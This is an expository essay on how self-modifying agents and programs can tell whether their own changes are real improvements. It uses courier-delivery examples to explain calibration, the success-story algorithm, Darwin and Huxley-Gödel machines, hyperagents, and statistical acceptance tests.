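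A coherent forecaster needs no evidence of her accuracy to be certain that she is well calibrated. Suppose one such forecaster is sure that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, with independent tosses, and another is sure that the figure is 20%. Both are certain of being well calibrated, and at least one is wrong. If the courier program likewise assigned probability 1 to a rule succeeding 80% of the time, and only 60 of the next 100 parcels arrived on time, it would have to treat this as bad luck with a probability of about four in a million and go on forecasting 80%.

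A program that is open-minded about the success rate will learn from those 100 parcels, and its forecasts will move towards 60%. But it too starts out certain that it will be well calibrated, and it can also be wrong about this. Suppose a dispatcher prioritizes the parcels that the program forecasts are likely to be late. Every parcel given less than a 50% chance of arriving on time then arrives on time, and every other parcel arrives late. No fixed method of forecasting can be well calibrated here. The program gives each of these outcomes a probability of at most one half, so it gives n of them in a row a probability of at most 0.5ⁿ, and an endless run a probability of zero.

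Dawid thought his theorem undermined the idea that coherence is all one should ask of a forecaster. Under the theorem, a coherent agent can think it quite likely that its next 50 forecasts will look bad, but it can't treat lasting miscalibration as a real possibility while it keeps to its own probabilities. When human statisticians expect 80 parcels to arrive on time and only 60 do, they usually abandon the model. Coherence doesn't tell them how to do that.

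A guarantee of probable improvement allows harmful changes with a probability of at most δ. If the agent calculates δ from its own model of the world, the guarantee is only as reliable as that model, and the agent's confidence in the model is no extra evidence for it. The agent can test the model by comparing its forecasts with outcomes, because the forecasts can turn out to be wrong, as long as the agent doesn't also decide what the outcomes were.

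### Rules and judgement

An agent that judges its rules by further rules needs some way to choose those as well. In his book *Rationality* (1988), the philosopher Harold Brown used this regress to argue against what he called the classical model, on which a conclusion is rational only if it follows from acceptable premises by acceptable rules. If another rule makes those rules acceptable, that rule needs to be justified too, and if nothing does, the choice of rules is arbitrary.

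Brown's alternative relies on judgement, by which he means the ability to assess a situation and its evidence and reach a reasonable decision without following rules. He requires the person judging to know the subject, have the relevant skill, submit her conclusion to other competent people, and reconsider it in light of their criticism. Trudy Govier, who largely adopts his account, adds that every activity involves decisions its rules don't settle, so we often have to rely on judgement.

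Siegel (2002), in *Rationality And Judgment*, agrees with Brown that rules aren't enough, since it takes judgement to decide whether a rule applies to a case. But he thinks Brown can't explain the difference between good and bad judgement. If judgements are reasonable by definition, we need another word for decisions that only look like judgements (Siegel suggests "shmudgments"), and we still have to tell the two apart. If instead a judgement is rational because someone reached it by following Brown's procedure, it would be rational whatever its content, and the opposite judgement would be rational too if the same procedure had led to it.

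Siegel argues that people can judge well without consulting rules, but that nobody can evaluate their judgements without relying on rules at some point. Calling a judgement good means applying a criterion to it, and a criterion has to treat like cases alike, which makes it a rule. For example, Govier thought that her daughter's teacher was wrong to ask nine-year-olds to write an essay evaluating their own characters and achievements. If Govier's reasons were good, they must apply to nine-year-olds in general and not just to her daughter. Siegel doesn't think that this reliance on rules restarts the regress, because an agent can question any rule when the need arises without justifying all of them in advance.

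Siegel seems right about evaluation, although the consistency he requires is a weak test. A dispatcher fails it if she drops one route after two late parcels in the rain but keeps her favourite after the same result. If she drops every route that has two late parcels, she is consistent but will still drop many good routes because of bad luck. Brown's requirement that she consult other people might help with that, provided they didn't all learn to judge routes from her.

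In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock explains how people avoid the regress in practice. Someone who had to look up a rule before each step of reasoning would need to reason about how the rule applied, and so would never start. People apply most rules without looking them up, as they do when riding a bicycle. A cyclist who leans too far can tell that something is wrong before she falls, and an expert golfer can often feel that a stroke was bad. Pollock thinks people notice faulty reasoning in the same way, though not with complete reliability. They notice departures from the rules they have learned, so a golfer who has practised a poor swing for 20 years will feel that something is wrong when he accidentally swings well.

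### Improving without a certificate

Reliabilists can accept all this and still say that a method may work even if no one can show that it does. Suppose the courier program considers 100 changes, of which 30 would help and 70 would do harm. If its appraisal judges 90% of each kind correctly, it accepts 27 good changes and seven bad ones, and will probably end up better off. If its appraisal judges only half of each kind correctly, it accepts 15 good changes and 35 bad ones. In either case, if the program reviewed its accepted changes by the same appraisal, it would approve all of them. So although the reliable program has improved, its approval of its own changes is no evidence that it has.

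Some philosophers have tried to show that reliabilism doesn't support Roxanne's log. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, argues that the objection depends on too crude a notion of "reliable". Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues against the opposite view, that nobody can learn from a source before knowing that it is reliable, because he thinks it demands too much intellectual sophistication.

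Coherentists look for support in how beliefs fit together. Suppose Roxanne has three instruments that work on different principles, and each indicates only whether the tank is full. If every reading were an independent coin flip, the chance that all three would agree on ten mornings in a row would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. When they do agree, chance is a poor explanation, and she didn't have to certify any of the instruments first. However, three instruments that were always wrong would also agree every morning, and so would three that shared a faulty sensor. To rule out such cases, she needs a reason to think that instruments are seldom wrong together. Alston argues more generally that a coherentist could support the claim that coherent beliefs tend to be true only by showing that this claim also belongs to a coherent set of beliefs.

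Reflective equilibrium is a version of this idea that allows for revision. Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it. One compares general rules with judgements about particular cases, changes a rule if it leads to a conclusion one can't accept, and gives up a judgement if it conflicts with a rule one won't change. Pollock describes how Goodman overturned the rule of induction that seeing As that are Bs always supports the claim that all As are Bs. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if first examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue, so the rule also supported the conclusion that emeralds first examined later would be blue. Everyone agreed that this was absurd, so the rule had to change.

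But people can also reach equilibrium around a mistake. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some gamblers believe a long run of red makes black more likely on the next spin. They may endorse both the general rule and each application of it, and see no conflict. Recording a few thousand spins would help them find the error, but checking their beliefs for consistency won't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, defends a similar kind of self-examination in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). If someone asked him why he trusts induction, he would have to say that it has worked before, which is itself an inductive argument. He imagines creatures who expect the opposite of whatever has happened so far. When someone asks why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, and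 their circular reasoning is as consistent as ours. Some philosophers look for a non-circular justification, and argue that induction must succeed in the long run if any method can.

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to look for an argument that would persuade a mind with no assumptions, because such a mind couldn't reason at all. An agent has to examine its methods with the mind it has, and should use the best methods it knows. He distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning because the examination may lead the agent to change the methods it started with, and because every belief remains open to question. This is reasonable advice for an agent whose starting methods are fairly good, but it doesn't help the creatures in his own example, who expect the opposite of what happened in the past.

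Human reasoning provides some evidence that a mind can correct itself with the faculties that made the mistake. Pollock discusses an experiment by Peter Wason in which people see four cards, each with a colour on one side and a suit on the other. The visible sides show red, black, a spade and a diamond, and people must say which cards to turn over to test whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most choose the red card and the diamond. Turning over the diamond is useless because the claim allows diamonds of either colour, but the spade would refute the claim if its back were red. Most people who get this wrong need someone else to start them off, but they can then see their mistake and reason their way to the right answer with the same minds that got it wrong.

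Roxanne doesn't need a perfect dipstick either. If hers is right nine times in ten and its errors are independent of the gauge's, it will agree with an excellent gauge 89.2% of the time and with a useless one 50% of the time. Ten agreements in a row would have a likelihood ratio of about 327, enough to take her from even odds to 99.7% confidence that the gauge is excellent. This assumes that the dipstick does better than chance and fails independently, which she can't confirm with any number of gauge readings. She could test the dipstick by filling the tank from a measured can, but then she would have to trust the can. Every check relies on some assumption, but she can still find out if the gauge is bad and replace it.

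## Crediting a change with what followed it

An agent with an accurate gauge still has to decide which of its changes to credit for a good reading. Suppose that in March the courier program starts to log how long the van waits at each address. Logging takes a few seconds per stop and doesn't make any parcel arrive sooner. In May the program uses the log to reorder its rounds, and many more parcels arrive on time. If the program compares the weeks just before and after each change, it will conclude that the May change was excellent and the March change was a small waste of time, even though it couldn't have made the May change without the March one.

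To value a change that enables others, an agent has to count what happened long afterwards, including the results of later changes. But the longer it waits, the more other things will have affected those results.

### The success-story algorithm

In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) consider an agent that has only one life and can't replay any part of it. The only evidence such an agent has about a past change is the reward per unit of time it has earned since then. Their success-story algorithm counts all of that reward, whichever later changes helped to earn it. It also counts all the time, including time spent on learning and testing, so a change that takes long to work out has to lead to enough extra reward to make up for that time.

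Write R(t) for the total reward from the start of the agent's life to time t. Before each change, the agent saves a copy of whatever it is about to overwrite. It puts the copy on a stack, a pile from which it can only remove the top item. Every so often it runs a check, which can add a checkpoint to the stack, recording the time and the total reward so far. At time t, the check goes as follows:

1. If the stack contains no checkpoint, store (t, R(t)) as one and stop.
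2. Otherwise, take the newest checkpoint, (t′, R(t′)), and the one below it, (t″, R(t″)). If there is none below it, use time 0 and reward 0.
3. Compare the reward per unit of time since t′, which is [R(t) − R(t′)] / (t − t′), with the reward per unit of time since t″, which is [R(t) − R(t″)] / (t − t″).
4. If the rate since t′ is higher, keep everything, store (t, R(t)) as a new checkpoint and stop.
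5. If it isn't, use the saved copies to restore the rules as they were at t′, remove that checkpoint, and return to line 1.

The agent undoes changes from the top of the stack, so it can't undo an old change without also undoing the newer ones. It also keeps or undoes all changes made between the same two checks together, so it can keep a harmful change that was made alongside a very good one.

Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the surviving checkpoints, oldest first, just before the check stores a new one. They satisfy what Schmidhuber and colleagues call the success-story criterion:

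R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The agent has earned reward faster since each surviving checkpoint than since the one before it. The check only needs to compare the two most recent surviving checkpoints, because at the previous check the reward rate was already rising from one stretch between checkpoints to the next. If the newest stretch has a higher rate than the one before it, it also has a higher rate than all the earlier ones.

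### A worked example

Suppose the courier program earns one point for each parcel that arrives on time, and measures time in deliveries. It runs its first check after 100 deliveries, when it has 40 points. The stack is empty, so it stores the checkpoint (100, 40). It then adopts a rule that sends harbour parcels by ferry.

After 200 deliveries it has 90 points. It has earned 50/100 = 0.50 points per delivery since the checkpoint and 90/200 = 0.45 since the start, so it keeps the ferry rule and stores (200, 90). Next it adopts a rule against delivering at lunchtime. After 300 deliveries it has 130 points, and the check compares two rates:

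- since the lunchtime rule: (130 − 90)/(300 − 200) = 0.40
- since the ferry rule: (130 − 40)/(300 − 100) = 0.45

The rate since the lunchtime rule is lower, so the program undoes that rule and removes its checkpoint. It then returns to line 1 and compares again:

- since the ferry rule: 0.45
- since the start: 130/300 ≈ 0.433

The ferry rule stays, and the program stores (300, 130).

The ferry rule's 0.45 includes the 100 deliveries made under the lunchtime rule. A change therefore gets credit for what it made possible, but it can also get blamed for a later mistake. If only 30 of those last 100 parcels had arrived on time, the rate since the ferry rule would have been 80/200 = 0.40, no higher than the rate since the start, 120/300 = 0.40, and the program would have undone both rules.

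The timing of the checks also matters. Suppose that after the first 100 deliveries the program starts its log of waiting times, which reduces its earnings from 40 to 30 points per 100 deliveries. After another 100, it uses the log to reorder its rounds and earns 70 points from the next 100. A check at 200 deliveries would compare 0.30 points per delivery since the log began with 70/200 = 0.35 overall, and the program would undo the log before it had been useful. A check at 300 would compare 100/200 = 0.50 since the log began with 140/300 ≈ 0.47 overall, and the program would keep both changes.

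Schmidhuber and colleagues see no good way to schedule checks in advance, because nobody knows how long a reward will take to arrive. They let the agent's own rules influence the timing, so that it can learn when to wait. A later summary, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011), describes this as learning to extend each evaluation until the reward statistics are reliable. This also means that a change to the rules can postpone the check that might undo it.

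### When the world changes at the same time

The criterion holds after every check, in any environment. But it describes only the rewards the agent has already received, and doesn't compare them with what the agent would have received without the change.

Suppose the courier program has 40 points after 100 deliveries and adopts a rule that lowers its score by 0.05 points per delivery. On the same day a new bridge opens, which makes every delivery easier and adds 0.20 points. The program now earns 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.55 points per delivery. At 200 deliveries it has 95 points, and it keeps the rule because 0.55 is above its overall average of 95/200 = 0.475. Without the rule it would be earning 0.60. If roadworks had instead lowered its score by 0.20 points per delivery, the program would have dropped a rule that added 0.05 points, because its new rate of 0.25 would have been below its overall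 average of 65/200 = 0.325.

A lucky run of deliveries, like the bridge, can let a harmful rule survive, and the mistake may last. The agent can't remove the rule without first undoing every change above it on the stack, which won't happen as long as newer changes keep raising the rate.

So the algorithm guarantees a fact about the agent's record, which doesn't imply any of the four kinds of improvement in true performance. To draw conclusions about the future from that record, the agent has to assume that changes which have survived every check so far will remain useful. Schmidhuber and colleagues state this assumption and apply it only until the next check, when the algorithm tests each change again.

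They also acknowledge that in general environments, neither their algorithm nor any other can guarantee that reward per fixed interval will keep rising, or that the agent will find the best rules. They can't say how fast an agent will improve. If rewards are random, no lasting change can be justified, and if rewards fall steadily whatever the agent does, the agent can meet the criterion only by keeping no changes. They argue that in a more regular world the agent "cannot help getting better", because it will keep making and undoing changes until some meet the criterion. That is true if "better" means meeting the criterion, but the bridge example shows that a change can meet it and still do harm.

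### Undoing changes in a maze

The method did speed up learning in their experiments. In one, an agent had to find goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. It searched through short programs made of instructions such as "walk until the way to the left is free, then turn left", trying the more probable programs first. When a program reached a goal, the agent raised the probability of that program's instructions in later searches. It practised on four sets of goals in turn. The first set had four goals, and each later set added one harder goal.

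Without any learning, the search took 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals in the last set. An agent that had learned from the smaller sets needed 289,000 steps on its first try at that set, and one that also used the success-story algorithm needed 230,000. Over the whole experiment, undoing changes cut the total from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. By the end, the agent that never undid changes to its probabilities had accumulated 996 of them, and the one with the algorithm had kept 63.

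Undoing changes helped the agent return to instructions it had come to neglect. After it found the shortest program for the fifth goal, it strongly favoured that program's instructions. It could have reached the sixth goal by replacing the last instruction with a jump back to an earlier line, but it rarely tried jumps there. After a long time without enough new reward, the check undid some recent changes, jumps became more likely again, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. The algorithm also protected the agent from a badly chosen learning rate, which sets how much one success alters the probabilities. The agent solved every task at all the rates tested, from 0.01 to 0.95, whereas learning without the algorithm failed on many goals when the rate was high.

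In another experiment, the rules that the agent could change included the instructions for changing probabilities. The agent made about 500,000 self-modifications while learning to compute a series of increasingly difficult formulas, and only about 200 were still in force at the end. It soon began to modify itself much more often, then less often when there was little left to learn.

### Keeping every version

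An agent that can take the same test many times can run two versions of itself on the same tasks, rather than compare this month's results with last month's, so outside events between measurements don't affect the comparison. It can also save the versions that did badly, in case they lead to something better. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent built around a language model, does both (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but uses test results where that machine requires proofs.

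The search starts with one simple program that can run commands and edit files. The language model inside it never changes, but the program can rewrite the code around the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A version's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
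2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new version attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more, up to 200 on one of the benchmarks.
4. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original program. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. One would expect a lower score on the full benchmark after picking the highest of many noisy scores, but most of the gain remained.

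The improvements also carried over to conditions the search had not used. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original program's score, and the one developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the version developed on that benchmark scored 59.5%.

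They ran two controls. In one, the original program wrote all the modifications, so improved versions never modified others. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always continued from the latest version that could still edit code, so one poor change made later improvements harder. Both the self-modification and the archive therefore seem to contribute to the improvement.

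Two versions in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench version, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. If the system had kept only children that beat their parents, it would have lost this line at round 4. The archive keeps every working version, so its best score can never fall, although that score may be partly luck.

Zhang and colleagues say that their approach depends on the assumption that a program that does better on coding tests is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying itself is a coding task. But fixing a fault that someone has described is different from deciding what to change about oneself.

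### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption that a version's own score predicts how well its descendants will do. For the versions produced by a search, they measured the correlation between each version's score and the best score among its descendants, which would be 1 if the prediction were perfect. For the Darwin Gödel Machine it was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For another program, which always modifies the best version found so far, the figures were 0.44 and 0.27. So a version with a mediocre score may have better descendants than one with a high score. Noise in the test scores may explain part of the mismatch, since it weakens any correlation.

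The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define the clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, of version a as

CMP(a) = the expected performance of the version chosen from a's clade when the search ends.

If the search chooses well, this is the expected performance of the best version in the clade. No one knows that figure while the search is still running, so their program estimates it by pooling test results:

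estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by a and all its descendants / tests taken by a and all its descendants.

Suppose version A has passed 30 of 50 tests and version B has passed 25 of 50. Each of their children has taken 20 tests. A's two children passed 10 and 8, and B's three passed 13, 14 and 15. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 50%. But B looks like the better parent because its clade, which pools its results with its children's, has passed 67 of 110 tests (61%), while A's has passed 48 of 90 (53%).

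To test this estimate fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the version's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant. The remaining relatives' results still predicted the best descendant's score, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations give more weight to versions with more test results. Unweighted, they are 0.51 and 0.87, still higher than for the other two programs. However, each program's correlations were calculated from the versions it had produced, so the three programs weren't compared on the same versions. Pooling also gives the clade estimate more data, which would make it more accurate even if a version's own score were just as relevant.

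The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the estimate to choose which version to modify. For each version, it draws a random number from a bell-like distribution centred near the clade's pass rate, then modifies the version with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the clade has fewer results, so versions in little-tested clades still have some chance of being chosen. The machine separately chooses whether to create a new version or test an existing one again, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing.

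Allowed 800 test results, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The gap on Polyglot was similar, 30.5% against 27.1%. The difference in computing time was much larger. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also ran its steps in parallel and distributed its tests differently, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the clade estimate.

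In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting version also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, compared with 34.8% for the original program. The second result is better evidence of real improvement, because those tasks had no influence on which version the search selected.

### What an exact measure would allow

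Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem. If an agent could look up the exact CMP of any version, it could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. Their Theorem 1 relies on four conditions:

- Only the performance of the final version counts, and the agent earns nothing along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so a version's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it tries the task or on what happened before.
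- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof also assumes that the budget is finite and known, and that the machine fully knows how its performance will be measured. At each step the machine keeps either the current version or its modified child, and it can never return to a version it has discarded. Its final version must therefore come from the clade of the version it keeps. Under these conditions, each option's CMP is the expected final performance if the machine chooses that option, so the best decision is to choose the option with the higher CMP.

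The courier program doesn't meet the first two conditions, since it has to deliver parcels while it learns and can't rerun past traffic. The success-story algorithm was designed for that situation. A coding program on a fixed benchmark comes much closer to meeting the conditions, but it still has to estimate the CMP, and the theorem doesn't cover estimates. A pass rate is an average, whereas the CMP concerns the version chosen at the end. Three versions that score 20%, 20% and 80% average 40% if they take equally many tests, so they look worse than three that all score 50%, even though they include the best version. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by giving more tests to versions that do well, which moves the average towards the best score.

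A version the program has just written has no descendants or test results. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that the random draw for such a version is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the change contains. They built a predictor that scores an untested change using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the change. To calibrate it, they first had to test 96 other changes.

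They compared the predictor with two other ways of choosing parents, Huxley-Gödel selection and selection by the parent's score alone, using two language models and two benchmarks. The predictor had the highest average in all four settings, but its lead over Huxley-Gödel selection was small. They report an interval for that lead in only one setting, where it was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). Huxley-Gödel selection did better than the parent's score alone in every setting, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. That difference may only reflect a longer search, because Huxley-Gödel selection tested 144 or 176 new versions per run, while the parent-score method used most of its budget on calibration and tested only 24.

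### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its coding tools, but its designers didn't let it change the step that reads the test logs and writes the instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts. This matters most outside coding, because getting better at a task such as reviewing scientific papers doesn't make a program better at editing code.

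Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on two such tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the other was to design reward functions for training a simulated robot. They ran each method five times and report the median scores on tasks held back from the search:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
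| Modifying part fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The hyperagents did significantly better than either control, but not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions people had written for these tasks. The gain on paper review also looks larger than it is, because the original program scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. A program that guessed at random in that format would score about 0.5.

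A further experiment asked whether the hyperagents had become better at improving programs, or only better at the two tasks. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They chose hyperagents whose descendants had improved most, and gave less credit for gains that came many generations later, since those are harder to attribute to the ancestor. They then fixed the modifying part, let it produce new versions for 50 rounds, and measured how much better the best one was than the version it started from. By transferring the two parts separately, they could see which one was responsible:

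| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task part only | 0.10 |
| Modifying part only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came with the modifying part. This is stronger evidence than a success-story check could provide, because the experiment changed one part and kept the task and the number of rounds the same. The result for the task part is uncertain, though, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.56. The original program again started at zero because of its answer format, so some of the gain must have come from fixing the format.

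The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the modifying part keep changing and ran the search for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and the original 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have saved time, but there is little sign that it raised the level the program could eventually reach.

Some of the hyperagents' additions to themselves were ways of assigning credit. One hyperagent wrote code that subtracts the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five and treats a positive result as improvement. This resembles a success-story check, except that the tasks are fixed, so changes in the world can't affect the result. Another addition was a memory of what earlier changes had done. According to one entry, accuracy on paper review had dropped from 61% to 52% over two generations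 because a change made in between had overcorrected. The drop might have been partly luck, but the share of papers the program accepted had risen from 53% to 94% over the same two generations, which fits the diagnosis.

In the main experiments, hyperagents couldn't change how the system chose parents, which tasks it used or how it scored them. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a project that also lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, though its researchers call the work preliminary. If the evaluators change, an ancestor could get credit for descendants that scored better only because their test was easier.

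## Testing a change before adopting it

The success-story algorithm adopts a change first and checks it afterwards. An agent that can run both versions on the same tasks can avoid that risk by adopting the new version only if it outperforms the old one by more than chance would explain. The agent can use a statistical test to decide how large the difference must be, but the test is valid only under conditions that a self-modifying agent easily violates.

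### The utility problem

Even a correct rule that saves work every time the agent uses it can be a change for the worse. Steven Minton noticed this in the 1980s while working on PRODIGY, a program that solved planning problems, such as stacking blocks or scheduling jobs in a workshop, by searching through possible sequences of actions. After a search, PRODIGY worked out why some choices had failed and wrote control rules, which told it what to try or reject in similar situations. But it then had to check at every step whether each rule applied, and the checking could take longer than the search it avoided. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, therefore required a rule's total benefits to outweigh the total cost of checking it. Per problem, that gives

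utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking the rule.

Suppose the courier program learns a rule that saves four seconds of route planning whenever a certain street is closed. The street is closed for one plan in 20, and the program spends 0.3 seconds per plan checking whether the rule applies. The rule's utility is 4 × 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.1 seconds, so on average the program plans more slowly with the rule than without it.

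PRODIGY estimated this figure for each new rule and discarded the rules that took more computation than they saved. It kept only about 20% of them, and with those it solved problems two to three times faster, according to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Minton's book. Another remedy is to limit the computation in advance. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a way to learn rules that provably take no more computation to use than the problem solving they replace.

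Gratch and DeJong (1992) argue in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY estimated a rule's saving from a single example and ignored how rules affect one another. Suppose two of the courier's rules avoid the same dead end, which saves 0.5 seconds per plan on average, and each takes 0.3 seconds to check. Either rule alone makes the program 0.2 seconds faster per plan. Together they still save only 0.5 seconds but take 0.6 to check, so the program becomes 0.1 seconds slower. Gratch and DeJong found that PRODIGY could adopt sets of rules that made it up to ten times slower than before learning.

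### COMPOSER and PALO

Gratch and DeJong's program, COMPOSER, values a rule by how much it would change average planning time given the rules already in use. It works through a series of randomly drawn training problems:

1. It solves a problem with the rules it has adopted. It notes where each candidate rule would have applied, but doesn't follow it.
2. For each candidate, it adds up the search time the rule would have avoided and subtracts the time spent checking the rule.
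3. It drops any candidate whose average saving is reliably negative. If any are reliably positive, it adopts the one with the highest average.
4. After adopting a rule, it throws away its figures for the remaining candidates, because they describe a planner it no longer uses.

"Reliably" means that the number of problems n has passed a threshold:

n > (a × s / x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average saving so far, s is roughly its standard deviation from problem to problem, and a depends on the permitted error. For a 10% error level, a is about 1.645. If a rule saves 0.2 seconds on average with a standard deviation of one second, COMPOSER needs 68 problems.

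The error level is approximate because the formula assumes that an average of many savings follows a bell curve. Suppose a rule saves 0.2 seconds on most problems, but on one problem in 1,000 it leads the planner into a 500-second search. On average, the rule adds about 0.3 seconds per problem. But a sample of 68 problems has a 93% chance of including no such search, and COMPOSER would then probably adopt the rule.

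PALO ("probably approximately locally optimal"), which Russell Greiner and colleagues developed at about the same time, gives a stricter guarantee. It keeps the chance of making any mistake across the whole series of changes below the chosen level, whereas COMPOSER controls the error of each decision separately. PALO's bounds hold for any distribution of savings, as long as the largest effect a rule can have on a single problem is known. It also stops learning once it has probably reached a planner that no single available change would improve by much. A better planner may still exist, but reaching it would take several changes at once, or a change that looks harmful at first.

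PALO needs a lot of data to do this. If a rule could make any one problem up to 15 seconds faster or slower to solve, a bound of this kind needs about 26,000 problems to confirm an average saving of 0.2 seconds with at most a 10% chance of error, even when there is only one candidate rule.

Gratch and DeJong compared the methods on three kinds of planning problem, with 100 training problems each. COMPOSER did best on all three. On one of them it was right to adopt no rules, since the rules that PRODIGY adopted there slowed it down. PALO adopted no rules within 100 problems on any of the three, so they let it continue until it had adopted one rule or seen 10,000 problems. They had written their own version of PALO and had to guess some of its settings, so the comparison may be unfair to it. But a method that guards against rare disasters will always need more evidence than one that assumes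 they don't happen.

### How many trials a guarantee needs

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives an acceptance rule of the stricter kind for programs that propose their own successors. The courier could apply it by replaying stored deliveries with both versions. Each delivery gets a difference D, which is +1 if only the new version would have been on time, −1 if only the old one would have, and 0 otherwise. Let m be the number of deliveries and δ the permitted probability of accepting a change that doesn't help. The program accepts the change only if

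average of D > √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from the true mean. At 1% error, a measured gain of two percentage points is enough only if

m ≥ 2 × ln(100) / 0.02² ≈ 23,000.

If the courier tested a change on only the 200 stored trips in its first acceptance rule, the change would need a gain of more than 21 points to pass. Even 23,000 trials protect only against accepting a useless change. The program will still reject about half of the changes whose true gain is exactly two points, because they will not score above the threshold.

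The rule is often more cautious than it needs to be. In Lu's example, with 16 trials and a permitted error of 5%, a useless change is equally likely to win or lose each trial. The rule requires 13 wins, so the true chance of wrongly accepting the change is about 1%. The excess caution is greater when the two versions rarely differ. If one version beats the other on only 10% of the courier's deliveries, the rule needs 23,000 deliveries, while a test that relies on the bell curve, as COMPOSER does, needs about 1,350.

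### Testing many proposals

A low error rate for each test doesn't mean that most accepted changes are good. Suppose an agent tests 100 proposals, of which ten would help. Its test accepts 80% of helpful changes and 5% of the others. It will accept eight good changes and, on average, 4.5 that don't help, so

4.5 / (8 + 4.5) = 36%

of the accepted changes don't help. If only one proposal in 100 would help, the figure rises to 86%. An agent may well move from the first situation towards the second as it improves, because it makes the easy improvements first.

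An agent that tests many proposed changes can limit its overall risk of accepting a useless one by sharing one error budget, δ, among all its proposals. It gives proposal i a limit δᵢ on the probability of being accepted if it is useless, and chooses these limits so that they add up to at most δ. The probability of accepting any useless change in the whole run is then at most δ. Lu proves that this holds even when each proposal depends on the results of earlier ones, provided that every test stays within its error limit given everything that happened before it. Rejected proposals use up their shares of the budget too.

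If the agent doesn't know how many proposals it will make, it can set

δᵢ = 6δ / (π²i²),

because the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With a total budget of 1% and a measured gain of two points, the hundredth proposal gets an error share of about 0.00006% and needs about 71,600 trials. That is three times as many as a single test at 1%, but the number grows slowly after that, and the ten-thousandth proposal needs about 117,600. The choice of shares matters a great deal. Lu mentions halving the share each time, which also keeps the total within δ but would require about 369,600 trials for the hundredth proposal.

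With this budget, the expected number of useless changes accepted among the 100 proposals falls from 4.5 to at most 0.01. The agent can still find larger improvements, since with 71,600 trials a change with a true gain of three points will pass more than 99% of the time.

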